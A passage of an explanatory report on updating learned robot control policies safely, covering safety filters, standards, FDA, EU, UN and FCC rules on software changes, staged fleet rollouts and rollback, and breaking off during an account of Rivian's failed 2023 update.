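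*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter designed for industrial use in which one parameter sets this trade-off. The paper also describes a faster learned approximation for machines with little computing time, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

### Stops, speeds and forces

Factory robots have long had simpler safety functions. A protective stop halts the robot in certain situations, such as when someone opens a gate. Speed and separation monitoring tracks the distance to the nearest person and slows the robot so that it can always stop before contact. It uses a stopping-distance calculation like the one for light curtains. Force limits allow contact but cap how hard the robot may press or strike, with lower caps for the face than for the thigh.

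These functions can fail too. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades each function from performance level a to e by its average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level a allows up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, level d fewer than one in a million hours, and level e fewer than one in 10 million. Engineers calculate the rate from component failure rates, the use of duplicate channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. For software, the standard instead sets rules for writing and testing it. Demonstrating level d for a learned policy by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

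Even level d leaves some risk in a large fleet. A thousand robots that each work 6,000 hours a year could have up to six dangerous failures of a level d function annually. Each failure leaves a robot without that protection until someone notices, but it injures someone only if the policy also does something dangerous in the meantime.

A new policy can change the risk even when the safety function stays the same. Suppose a protective stop fails on 1 in 100,000 occasions when a robot needs it. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 needs the stop once a day, it fails about once every 100 days across the fleet. If a new policy works closer to people and needs the stop ten times a day, it would fail about once every 10 days. An operator should compare how often the stop triggers before and after each update.

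### Robots that fall when they stop

Every fallback needs a state in which the robot can safely remain. A wheeled vehicle can usually stand still, but Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so its fallback may be to fly in circles. A standing humanoid has a similar problem, because it falls if it stops balancing.

Agility Robotics first added a safety controller outside Digit, its warehouse humanoid, but the robot fell when communication between them failed, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. The company then moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power. The onboard controller's functions meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility Robotics still kept every Digit at customers'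 sites behind barriers.

A controlled stop depends on working legs and balance software. If the robot balances with a learned policy, an update may also change how it stops. The maker would then have to retest stopping and sitting down with each update, or keep an older balance controller for emergencies.

The standards for such robots aren't finished. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories, according to the proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1. The new standard was a working draft in June 2025. A year later ISO listed it as a committee draft open for consultation, with a wider enquiry and publication still ahead. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it.

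The draft covers industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not help the operator of a humanoid robot in a theme park. A separate Part 2 will cover integrating the robots into a workplace, and it would not help that operator either.

### A robot that sits down when people approach

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. When the robot detects someone, it can move away, stop or sit. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Kneeling reduces the distance it could fall. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) nevertheless describes legged humanoids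 as less predictable than similar robots on wheels, and a bigger risk to people nearby.

Digit 5 uses AI to recognise people. Part of its safety function is therefore a learned model, which weakens the argument that safety evidence stays valid after updates. A light curtain reacts to anything that blocks its beams, but a learned detector might miss someone crouching behind a box. The maker would have to retrain the detector to fix this, and the new version could miss people the old one detected. Agility says that makers must monitor such models in service for problems including drift.

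The company's record so far doesn't show how reliable the detector is. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if there were no dangerous failures in that time, it would support an upper limit of only about one failure per 22,000 hours, which is far short of level d. Most of those hours presumably came from earlier Digits, which worked behind barriers and so rarely had anyone nearby to detect.

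### The wrong medicine

A filter that measures only speed, separation and force will not stop a robot from handing a patient the wrong medicine, leaving a hot pan within a child's reach or pouring bleach into a bucket that already contains acid, as long as the robot moves slowly and gently and keeps a safe distance. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a related argument from Erikk Cass of iMerit that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something earlier in its decision-making has already gone wrong.

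A fixed check can deal with some of these hazards. Before releasing a box of tablets, the robot could scan its barcode and compare it with the patient's prescription. Engineers can verify that check easily, and a new policy doesn't affect it. But it covers only one hazard, and nobody could write such a check for every hazard in a home. It also fails if someone has moved the tablets to an unmarked cup.

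Some recent filters check plans as well as movements. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a high-level command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Engineers can define those conditions exactly, but a rule such as "Don't give this person anything harmful" is much harder to define, and checking it requires recognising both the object and the person.

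Researchers have therefore begun to use learned models for this part. In one approach, they ask a language model which combinations of objects are dangerous, such as a cup of water above a laptop, and turn its answers into barrier functions for an ordinary filter. The filter enforces those barriers precisely, but it can't protect against hazards the language model left out.

A learned filter can still be worth having. If a policy picks the wrong medicine once in 10,000 deliveries and the filter catches 95% of those errors, a wrong medicine reaches a patient once in 200,000 deliveries. This assumes that the policy and the filter make mistakes independently. If they share a base model, both may misread the same label. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or sensors reduces shared faults. A barcode reader would therefore be a better check on a camera-based policy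 than a second camera model.

The learned filter also needs updates. When a drug company redesigns its packaging, an unchanged filter may start to reject the right box or accept the wrong one. If the maker retrains the filter, the evidence for the old version no longer fully applies. The maker could at least replace the policy and the filter in separate releases, so that one of them always has a service record.

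### How fixed functions age

A safety function can become unsafe even if nobody changes its software, because its settings are based on the robot as it was when new. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees based on a mathematical model no longer hold when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

The robot from the earlier example, driving at a shelf at 2 m/s, now has a Simplex monitor that starts full braking 1 m away. With new brakes the robot stops just in time. If wear has cut its braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², it hits the shelf at 1 m/s. A payload that raises the total mass by a third has the same effect, even with new brakes. If a distance sensor has slipped and reads 30 cm too far, braking starts at 70 cm and the robot hits the shelf at about 1.1 m/s. In all three cases the monitor still calculates that the robot can stop in time.

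Engineers can allow for brake wear in advance, as they do with a light curtain. If the formula uses 1.5 m/s², braking begins at 1.33 m, so the robot is slower than it needs to be while its brakes are new. Alternatively, the robot could measure its deceleration at every stop and adjust the value in the formula. A faulty measurement might then make the brakes seem better than they are, so it would be safer to let the software lower the assumed deceleration by itself but require a technician to raise it.

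A safety function also has to respond to faults in its own sensors. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene if a system it relies on has failed, since a wrong navigation signal might make it pull the aircraft towards the ground. That is reasonable with a pilot on board, but a robot with no human operator should slow down or move to a safe position when its safety sensors fail.

Staff may also switch off a safety function that interrupts them too often. During Auto GCAS's development, one pilot predicted that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up. Workers might be tempted to cover the sensors of a humanoid that kneels every time someone walks past, especially after a warehouse has rearranged its aisles and more people pass the robot than its designers expected.

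## Which software changes need a regulator's approval

A maker that has tested a new policy may still need a regulator's permission to install it. Regulators have traditionally approved a fixed version of a product. The American system for medical devices, for example, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A robot that gets a new policy every four weeks doesn't fit that expectation, so each regulator needs a rule for deciding when an updated robot is still the product it approved.

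Many robots can receive software updates without a regulator's approval. No US agency reviews the safety of a warehouse robot's software before sale. US law also lets car makers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo needs no federal approval for an ordinary update. NHTSA can still act afterwards if the update is defective.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and has the most developed rules for AI that changes after sale. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need its authorisation before selling them, and again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker can describe such changes in advance in an optional predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again. Congress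 put these plans into law in December 2022.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a change control plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

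The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the maker can test. In one of its hypothetical examples, intensive care software monitors heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms while keeping the share of real emergencies it catches within a set margin of the original. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

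The modification protocol describes how, for each change, the maker will collect and label data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance, and deliver the update. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model. It tests the new version against both the original and the latest one. The tests include any hardware the software controls, so a robot maker would have to test the arm as well as the policy. The guidance also includes a question about whether the maker has criteria for rolling devices back to an earlier software version.

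The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together, since individually harmless changes may be harmful in combination. For example, a surgical robot might safely move faster or use a camera that sends fewer images per second, but doing both could leave it too little time to react.

### From a planned change to a release

When a maker with an authorised plan wants to change its device, it works through these steps:

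1. It checks whether the plan lists the change. If not, the FDA's ordinary rules apply, and a significant change needs a new application.
2. It checks whether it followed the protocol's methods and met the pass marks. If not, it will probably need a new application even though the plan lists the change.
3. If the change passes both checks, the maker records the change and its analysis, updates the instructions for users where necessary, and releases it.

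A change can fail the second step for reasons unrelated to performance. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to determine the right answers by a method that isn't in the plan. The maker needs a new application because the FDA never reviewed that method.

If a retrained model misses a pass mark, the maker has to record the failure and leave that change out. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a broken test computer. Otherwise, a maker could retrain and retest until some version passed by luck. Under the guidance, makers who reuse test data should explain how they will prevent this bias, but there is no general limit on how many versions they may test.

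If a maker ignores its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship across state lines. The agency could also seek a court order or seize the devices.

### Changes that don't fit a plan

A change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. It should generally also keep the same indications (the conditions and patients the device is for), because the FDA finds it difficult to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for new conditions or patients.

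The FDA's examples show where this limit falls. Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions could move to new smartphones without a new application if their cameras met a minimum specification in the plan. Using a heat-sensing camera that the plan didn't mention would need a new application, and so would offering a version for patients instead of doctors. In another example, software checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its maker trains it to find collapsed lungs as well. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it still needs a new application because the FDA hasn't assessed that use.

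A plan could cover a robot's further practice at gripping the same instruments, but usually not a new skill. This is a problem for makers of general-purpose humanoids, who sell them partly on the promise that they will learn new tasks.

In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), the agency's Nicholas Petrick called replacing conventional software with a learned model "a little bit problematic", because testing the AI may need very different studies from those that supported the original software. Boston Dynamics made a similar replacement when it gave its robot Spot a learned walking policy. Spot isn't a medical device, but a maker of walking aids that did the same would probably have to apply to the FDA again.

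The FDA will consider plans for devices that keep learning by themselves. It suggests that makers define limits on what automatic updates can change, and advises them to discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

### Why later products are compared with the original version

Most makers of moderate-risk devices get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, the law requires a comparison with the version that existed before those changes. For example, if the FDA clears version 1 of a device and the maker reaches version 4 under its plan, a competitor has to show equivalence to version 1. Version 4 can also serve as a predicate if the FDA later clears it through a new application.

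The likely reason is that the FDA examined version 1 itself, but for version 4 it examined only the method that produced it. The rule also limits gradual decline. Suppose the original makes errors in 5% of cases and each new version may be up to one percentage point worse than the version it is compared with. Ten changes could raise the error rate to 15% if makers compared each version only with the one before, but the rate can't exceed 6% if they compare every version with the original.

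A robot maker that updates its fleet's policy 13 times a year could likewise pass every comparison with the previous version and still have a noticeably worse robot after a few years. To detect this, the maker would need to keep the original policy, and a robot that can run it, for as long as the fleet is in service.

### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that a team led by Patryk Dabek of Washington University found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Public summaries for 72% of the plans mentioned a list of changes, a protocol, a way to notify users and an impact assessment. The researchers couldn't identify what was discouraging makers from using the plans.

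*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 170 devices with such plans by April 2026, apparently including some without AI. It examined 34 radiology AI devices, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025, so use is growing. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The makers may have given the FDA these details in confidence, but hospitals can't check them.

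At least one maker has used its plan to release a retrained model, an updated version of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original on patients whose data hadn't been used in training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, a check that could reveal some regressions hidden by the average.

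### Software updates in cars

In many countries outside the US, a car maker needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, sets rules for changing the software afterwards. The European Union has required all new cars to comply since July 2024.

The regulation covers the maker's process as well as the vehicle. The authority assesses how the maker manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must work out which systems it affects and whether it changes anything an approval covers, such as braking or steering. If it does, the maker needs an extended or new approval. Otherwise, the maker records its reasoning and can release the update.

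A software identification number, called the RXSWIN, links a car on the road to its approval. The X stands for the number of the relevant regulation, so the identifier for automated lane keeping, under UN Regulation 157, is R157SWIN. The maker records which software versions belong to each identifier and keeps data for checking that nobody has altered the software. An inspector can read the identifier through a standard connection and look up the approved software.

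A car's software identifier has to change only if an update leads to an extension of the existing approval or a new one. Two cars can therefore have the same identifier but different driving policies, if the maker has decided that the difference doesn't affect the approval. That decision is easy for a new music player but hard for a retrained policy, because retraining can change behaviour the maker didn't intend to change. The maker needs thorough regression tests before it can decide whether the update needs approval.

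Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping, so the UN has been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft requires a safety management system that authorities can audit, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and reports on the vehicle's performance in service. The UN's forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote on the draft for June 2026. Countries would then have six months to object, so the regulation could not take effect before about January 2027.

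### The EU's rules for machinery

Robot arms and humanoids sold in the EU will come under a new Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the maker carries out its own conformity assessment, and no authority approves the design. A change made after sale requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which has to meet all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change.
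- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new protective measures necessary, either guards or devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected part, or for the whole machine if the modification affects the whole machine's safety. Suppose a warehouse owner fine-tunes an arm's policy to handle knives, and the arm now needs an extra guard connected to its safety controller. The owner would have to assess the modified arm as a manufacturer would.

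Some dangerous changes fall outside this definition. If a retrained policy swings the arm closer to people but the existing sensors still stop the arm in time, the risk may have increased without requiring new protective measures. The manufacturer's own planned updates aren't substantial modifications either, although the manufacturer remains responsible for the machine's safety.

The regulation is stricter when machine learning performs a safety function. An independent body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This could affect a humanoid like Digit 5, which uses AI to recognise people and decide when to stop or kneel. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that learns only at the maker's premises and stays fixed between updates. A narrow reading would let the maker do its own assessment of such a model, even if it replaced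 the model every month.

Any machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, whether or not that behaviour performs a safety function. The maker's original risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise when the behaviour evolves as intended. This assessment resembles the FDA's impact assessment, but most makers wouldn't have to show it to a regulator before releasing an update.

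### Planned changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance in its technical documentation don't count.

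The EU AI Act's approach to planned changes is close to the FDA's but much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to describe the changes. The FDA would almost certainly reject "periodic retraining to improve performance" as too vague, but a provider under the Act might write that and learn it wasn't enough only when an assessor or a court rejected it.

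The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its duties for high-risk AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education. The original dates were 2 August 2027 for products and 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems.

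AI safety components in machines could have been subject to both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Under the amendment, most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to them directly. The European Commission will instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Until the Commission writes them, a robot maker can't know whether they will include an exception for planned changes.

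### How a rule on radio equipment could have blocked safety patches

Robots contain radios and other electronics, and most electronic devices need authorisation from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the country. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", which FCC (2026) describes as mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds, to its Covered List of equipment that poses a national security risk. New models on the list can't get authorisation.

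The full definition covers networked mobile robots that have sensors and software for tasks such as navigation and weigh more than 4.4 pounds, including any docking station. The software can include a model's weights, or parameters, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*. Fixed industrial arms, medical devices and connected vehicles are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that a robot designed in the US but assembled abroad would probably count as foreign-produced.

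Companies can still sell models that the FCC authorised before that date, and owners can keep using them. But an earlier rule would have prevented makers from updating them. An FCC authorisation covers a particular version, though a maker can normally alter it through a "permissive change" without a new authorisation. Minor changes, known as Class I, generally need no filing. For Class II changes, the maker must submit test results and wait for the FCC's acknowledgement before selling the modified equipment.

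In October 2025 the FCC stopped allowing permissive changes to equipment on the Covered List. When it added foreign-made robots to the list, the ban on permissive changes also applied to robots it had already authorised. A maker that discovered a security flaw couldn't have fixed it through a permissive change or obtained a new authorisation. The robot would have stayed legal to sell and use only if the flaw was left unrepaired.

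The FCC's engineering office prevented this with a waiver on the same day. The waiver, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), allows software updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" on models authorised before the listing, until at least 1 January 2029. These include updates that fix vulnerabilities, keep the robot working or make it compatible with a new operating system. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the government's reasons for the listing included a flaw that let a remote attacker take over certain humanoids and spread the attack to others nearby. Without the waiver, makers couldn't have fixed that kind of flaw in robots already in use.

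The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes, so a maker may be unable to get permission to switch to a different camera if the original goes out of production. The waiver is also short compared with a robot's life. For a robot bought in December 2026 and used for twelve years, it guarantees permission to send updates for only 25 of 144 months. A maker that promises ten years of support might later be legally barred from delivering fixes. The FCC may well extend the waiver, as it did in May 2026 for drones and routers, but owners can't rely on that.

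A maker can also seek conditional approval from the Department of War, which would permit new models and permissive changes, according to *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*. The maker must apply by 1 January 2028 and submit a plan to establish or expand manufacturing in the US. The department has no deadline for answering.

### One retrained grasping policy under each set of rules

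Suppose a maker retrains a grasping policy on recordings of failed picks, and the policy's success rate rises from 94% to 96%. The gripper and cameras stay the same, and a separate safety controller still limits speed and force. Whether the maker needs approval depends on which machine runs the policy and where that machine works.

| Machine | Approval for the new policy | What could change the answer |
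|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm in an American warehouse | Not needed | None of these rules apply, though the employer still has safety duties |
| The same arm in the EU, from January 2027 | Not needed if the maker planned the update | The policy takes over a safety function |
| Foreign-made mobile robot in the US, authorised before 28 July 2026 | Probably not needed, under the waiver | A new gripper or camera, or the end of the waiver |
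| Surgical robot in the US with an authorised plan | Not needed if the policy passes the plan's tests | A missed pass mark or a new kind of operation |
| Delivery van with an arm, under UN rules | Probably not needed | The update also affects steering or braking |

Whether the waiver covers an update to the mobile robot depends partly on the update's purpose. An update that makes the robot drop fewer heavy boxes reduces harm to people, so the waiver should cover it. An update that also lets the robot fold laundry is harder to justify as harm reduction, although the maker could argue that it is part of keeping the robot functional.

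The surgical robot faces the strictest test. Suppose its plan allows tissue to slip in at most 2% of 1,000 trials and requires the robot never to exceed a set force. If a new policy lets tissue slip in 1.4% of trials but exceeds the force limit twice, the maker can't release it. A warehouse operator with a similar result could install the policy the same day.

For the van, the maker has to show that the arm's software can't interfere with the driving systems, which is easier if the two run on separate computers. If the same learned model both drives the van and moves the arm, retraining it to grip parcels could also affect the driving, and the maker would have to test both.

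Of these procedures, only the FDA plan would require the maker to meet safety targets that a regulator had agreed for this policy. The FCC's rules deal with radio equipment and national security, and its waiver doesn't require evidence that a new policy is safer than the old one. An operator therefore shouldn't treat legal permission to install an update as evidence that it is safe.

### Arguments for and against approving changes in advance

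Waiting for approval can be dangerous when the current version has a known fault. If the fault injures one patient a month across a fleet, about three patients would be injured during a three-month review. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* argues that without well-designed plans, reviews could become a bottleneck that keeps improvements from patients. A robot maker that trains a new policy every four weeks would have three more candidates by the end of a three-month review of the first.

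A separate review of each update might also catch less than people expect. Reviewers mostly rely on the maker's own test results, so they are unlikely to find a one-in-a-million failure that those tests missed. Advance approval does give reviewers some control over the tests, because the maker has to commit to methods and pass marks before it knows the results and can't switch to a more favorable measure after a disappointing trial.

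The main argument against advance approval is that a regulator can't predict what retraining will do. A plan may list "better grip on plastic bags", but the new policy could also behave differently around glass, sharp tools or people. The protocol's tests will detect this only if they cover those situations. A plan for a learned policy should therefore require a search for negative flips across all the robot's tasks, including those the maker didn't intend to change.

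The FDA's methods for diagnostic software also don't fully suit robots. A maker of X-ray software can test a new model on stored images for which the correct answers are known. A robot maker can't rely on stored recordings and needs simulations or physical trials, which are harder to standardise and to keep separate from development. A doctor can also overrule a mistaken X-ray reading, but a robot may drop a patient before anyone can intervene.

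Faster approval also means more updates, each of which could introduce a fault. If 5% of updates cause a serious regression, a maker that releases 13 a year would introduce one about every 18 months, compared with about every five years for a maker that releases four. A maker with a plan could still release less often by saving routine improvements for a few large releases and sending only urgent fixes at once.

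The FDA is reconsidering how well its system suits models that keep changing. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with comments due by 19 October. *AI Medical Devices Keep Changing After Clearance* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the discussion paper describes the existing framework as designed for software that stops changing.

Advance approval seems reasonable for a robot with a narrow task, fixed hardware and failures common enough to measure in trials. It is much harder to justify for a household humanoid, because neither the maker nor the regulator can list the situations in which a new policy should be tested. Even for the narrow robot, the regulator could make the next update conditional on how the last one performed in service. The radiology study recommends that the FDA require standardised reporting of monitoring and other controls as a condition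 of authorising a plan.

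## Sending an update to thousands of machines

An update can pass every test and still fail in delivery. In November 2023 the American carmaker Rivian tested one build of its software with a group of users, then sent customers a different build by mistake. Before a new policy reaches a whole fleet, the maker has to make sure that each machine gets the tested software, that the software fits the machine's hardware, and that any remaining fault appears while only a few machines have the update.

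The car industry has had a standard for software updates since February 2023. ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering*, sets requirements for the update processes of carmakers and their suppliers but doesn't prescribe any technology, so each company has to choose its own tools for signing and delivering software.

### From a finished policy to a running robot

The maker first packs the policy with everything it depends on, such as the code that prepares camera images and the threshold of the failure detector. It then calculates a hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the package, and signs the hash with a secret key. Each robot holds a matching public key, which lets it check that the package came from the maker and arrived intact.

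A correctly signed package may still be wrong for a particular robot. Uptane, an open standard for securing updates to road vehicles, recommends that each package list the onboard computers it fits. Each computer checks that its model is on the list before installing. For a learned policy, the list should also cover cameras, grippers and joints. A policy might load without error on an arm whose wrist camera has a wider lens than the one it was trained with, and then misjudge distances.

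A policy with 7 billion parameters, the size of OpenVLA, occupies about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. One robot with a 100-megabit connection could download it in about 19 minutes, but 100 robots sharing that connection would need about 31 hours if each fetched its own copy. A warehouse operator could instead download one copy and distribute it to the robots over the local network.

A robot should be in a safe physical state before it installs an update. It shouldn't restart while holding a crate or blocking an aisle, and it shouldn't lose power during the installation. *Software Updates*, instructions from the Danish robot-arm maker Universal Robots, warns that switching off the control box during an update is likely to cause data loss and malfunction. A mobile robot could wait until it's in its charging dock with an empty gripper. A humanoid should sit down or hang from a stand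 first, because it can't balance while its computer restarts.

Duplicate storage partitions make a failed installation much less harmful. The machine has two slots, A and B, each able to hold a complete system. While the machine runs from A, the updater writes the new version to B, and the machine then restarts from B. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes how phones do this. After the restart, software has to mark slot B as successful. If that hasn't happened after several attempts to start from B, the phone goes back to A. A robot with two slots can keep working during the download and needs a safe state only for the restart. It also needs twice the storage, or 28 gigabytes for the policy in the earlier example.

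Android treats a slot as successful if the system can boot, run and update itself. A robot with a dangerous policy could do all three, so its maker should require self-tests before the robot marks the new slot as successful. The robot could check that its safety controller, joints and cameras respond, then run the policy on a few hundred stored images and compare the outputs with those the maker recorded. The outputs should match apart from small rounding differences, and a large mismatch would reveal a wrong build. Finally, the robot could replay a recorded motion, as in a periodic inspection, before it returns to work.

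### The first fifty robots

A staged rollout starts with a small part of the fleet and widens if no fault appears. If a fault occurs at an average rate of λ per hour on each machine, the chance that *n* machines will show it at least once in *t* hours is

1 − e^(−λ*nt*)

The expected number of occurrences is λ*nt*. For example, 50 robots running for 48 hours accumulate 2,400 robot-hours. A fault that occurs once per 1,000 robot-hours would appear 2.4 times on average, with a 91% chance of appearing at least once. A fault that occurs once per 100,000 robot-hours would have only a 2.4% chance of appearing.

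Even the rarer fault will occur about 2.4 times a day in a fleet of 10,000 robots working day and night. The table shows how the chance of seeing a fault grows if the maker widens the rollout to 500 robots for three days and then to 3,000 for a week.

| Robots on the new version | Hours at this stage | Total robot-hours so far | Fault once per 1,000 hours | Once per 10,000 hours | Once per 100,000 hours |
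|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 2,400 | 91% | 21% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 72 | 38,400 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 168 | 542,400 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The stages take 12 days in total, a large part of a four-week release cycle. Starting with 3,000 robots would be quicker, but a fault would affect more machines before engineers could respond. Suppose they need six hours to notice the problem and stop the rollout, and the fault causes one incident per 1,000 robot-hours. In that time it would cause an average of 0.3 incidents among 50 robots, 18 among 3,000, and 60 across the whole fleet.

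The formula gives the chance that a fault occurs, which is higher than the chance that anyone recognises it. If engineers notice only half of the occurrences, the 91% falls to 70%. Faults are especially hard to recognise when the old version has similar failures. If a robot running the old version drops a parcel every 1,000 hours, 50 robots would drop two or three in 48 hours. A new version that was twice as bad would drop about five, but the old one would drop five or more about 10% of the time by chance. Watching a similar group of robots that still run the old version helps, as does deciding in advance which events will stop the rollout immediately.

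Which robots get an update early matters as well as how many. Uptane's deployment guidance recommends trying an update on reserved vehicles before releasing it to the rest. A maker's reserved robots are probably newer and better maintained than its customers' robots, so the next group should include worn machines and every hardware variant.

### Hazards that the first group never meets

The formula assumes that every machine has the same fault rate at all times. Suppose a new policy makes a delivery robot slip on ice. In July the fault rate is zero, so the maker cannot see the fault, whether the first group has 50 robots or 5,000.

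Local hazards can go undetected in the same way. If 2% of sites have a glass wall that confuses the new policy, there is a 36% chance that a first group of 50 robots at randomly chosen sites will include none at a site with such a wall. If all 50 work in a city with no such sites, the problem will not appear. The maker can reduce this risk by drawing the first group from different climates and kinds of site.

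Some faults also take time to appear. A program that slowly fills its memory and crashes after ten days of continuous running won't crash in a 48-hour trial, however many robots take part.

Frequent updates make seasonal faults harder to find. If the maker releases a new version every four weeks, the version in use at the first frost may be only days old. The maker could include recordings from the previous winter in its tests and avoid sending a new policy to cold regions just before the weather changes. It would still need to treat the first icy week as a new trial, even if the rollout finished in October.

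### When a robot can't go back

Rollback is easiest just after a failed restart, when the software in the old slot still matches the machine. It gets harder the longer the new version runs, because other things change in the meantime.

Suppose an update stores calibration data in a new format, and a technician recalibrates the wrist camera a week later. If the operator then rolls back the update, the old software may be unable to read the new calibration file. If the rollback also restores the old calibration, the robot will correct for the camera's previous position. In the Universal Robots forum thread *Downgrade robot software*, a user advised restoring at least the robot's calibration after a downgrade, because the tool position would otherwise be inaccurate.

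Maps cause similar trouble. If a warehouse moves a row of racks on Wednesday and on Friday restores its mobile robots from a complete backup made the week before, the robots' maps will show the racks in their old positions. Makers can avoid some of these problems by storing maps and calibration separately from the software and by checking, before release, that the old version can read data written by the new one. When a policy is rolled back, the failure detector and threshold made for it should be restored too.

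A replacement part can prevent a robot from rolling back to older software. Universal Robots (2025) warned that a new type of joint for its e-Series arms needs version 5.20 or newer of PolyScope 5, the arms' software, and that an arm with older software may not start. An arm that gets one of these joints can't return to version 5.19, even if it ran that version before the repair. In *Downgrading vs. Restoring System Backup*, Universal Robots also tells customers not to install software released before the robot was made.

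Security rules restrict rollback too. An attacker might reinstall an old version to bring back a known flaw, so Uptane by default blocks any package with a lower release number than the one installed. To send an old version out again, the maker has to give it a higher number and sign it with offline keys. That takes time, so it makes sense to prepare the package before the rollout begins.

A successful rollback also restores the faults that the update fixed. If the robot sometimes hit people under the old policy and drops parcels under the new one, rolling back would make it more dangerous. It might be better for the operator to keep the new version and limit what the robot carries until the maker can correct the new fault.

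### Failed updates at Rivian and Jeep

Rivian sent out update 2023.42 on 13 November 2023. Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious* reports that the company's software chief, Wassim Bensaid, blamed a "fat finger" for sending out the wrong build with the wrong security certificates. Devices use these digital credentials to decide which software and services to trust. The mistake disabled the infotainment system, including the vehicle's main screen.

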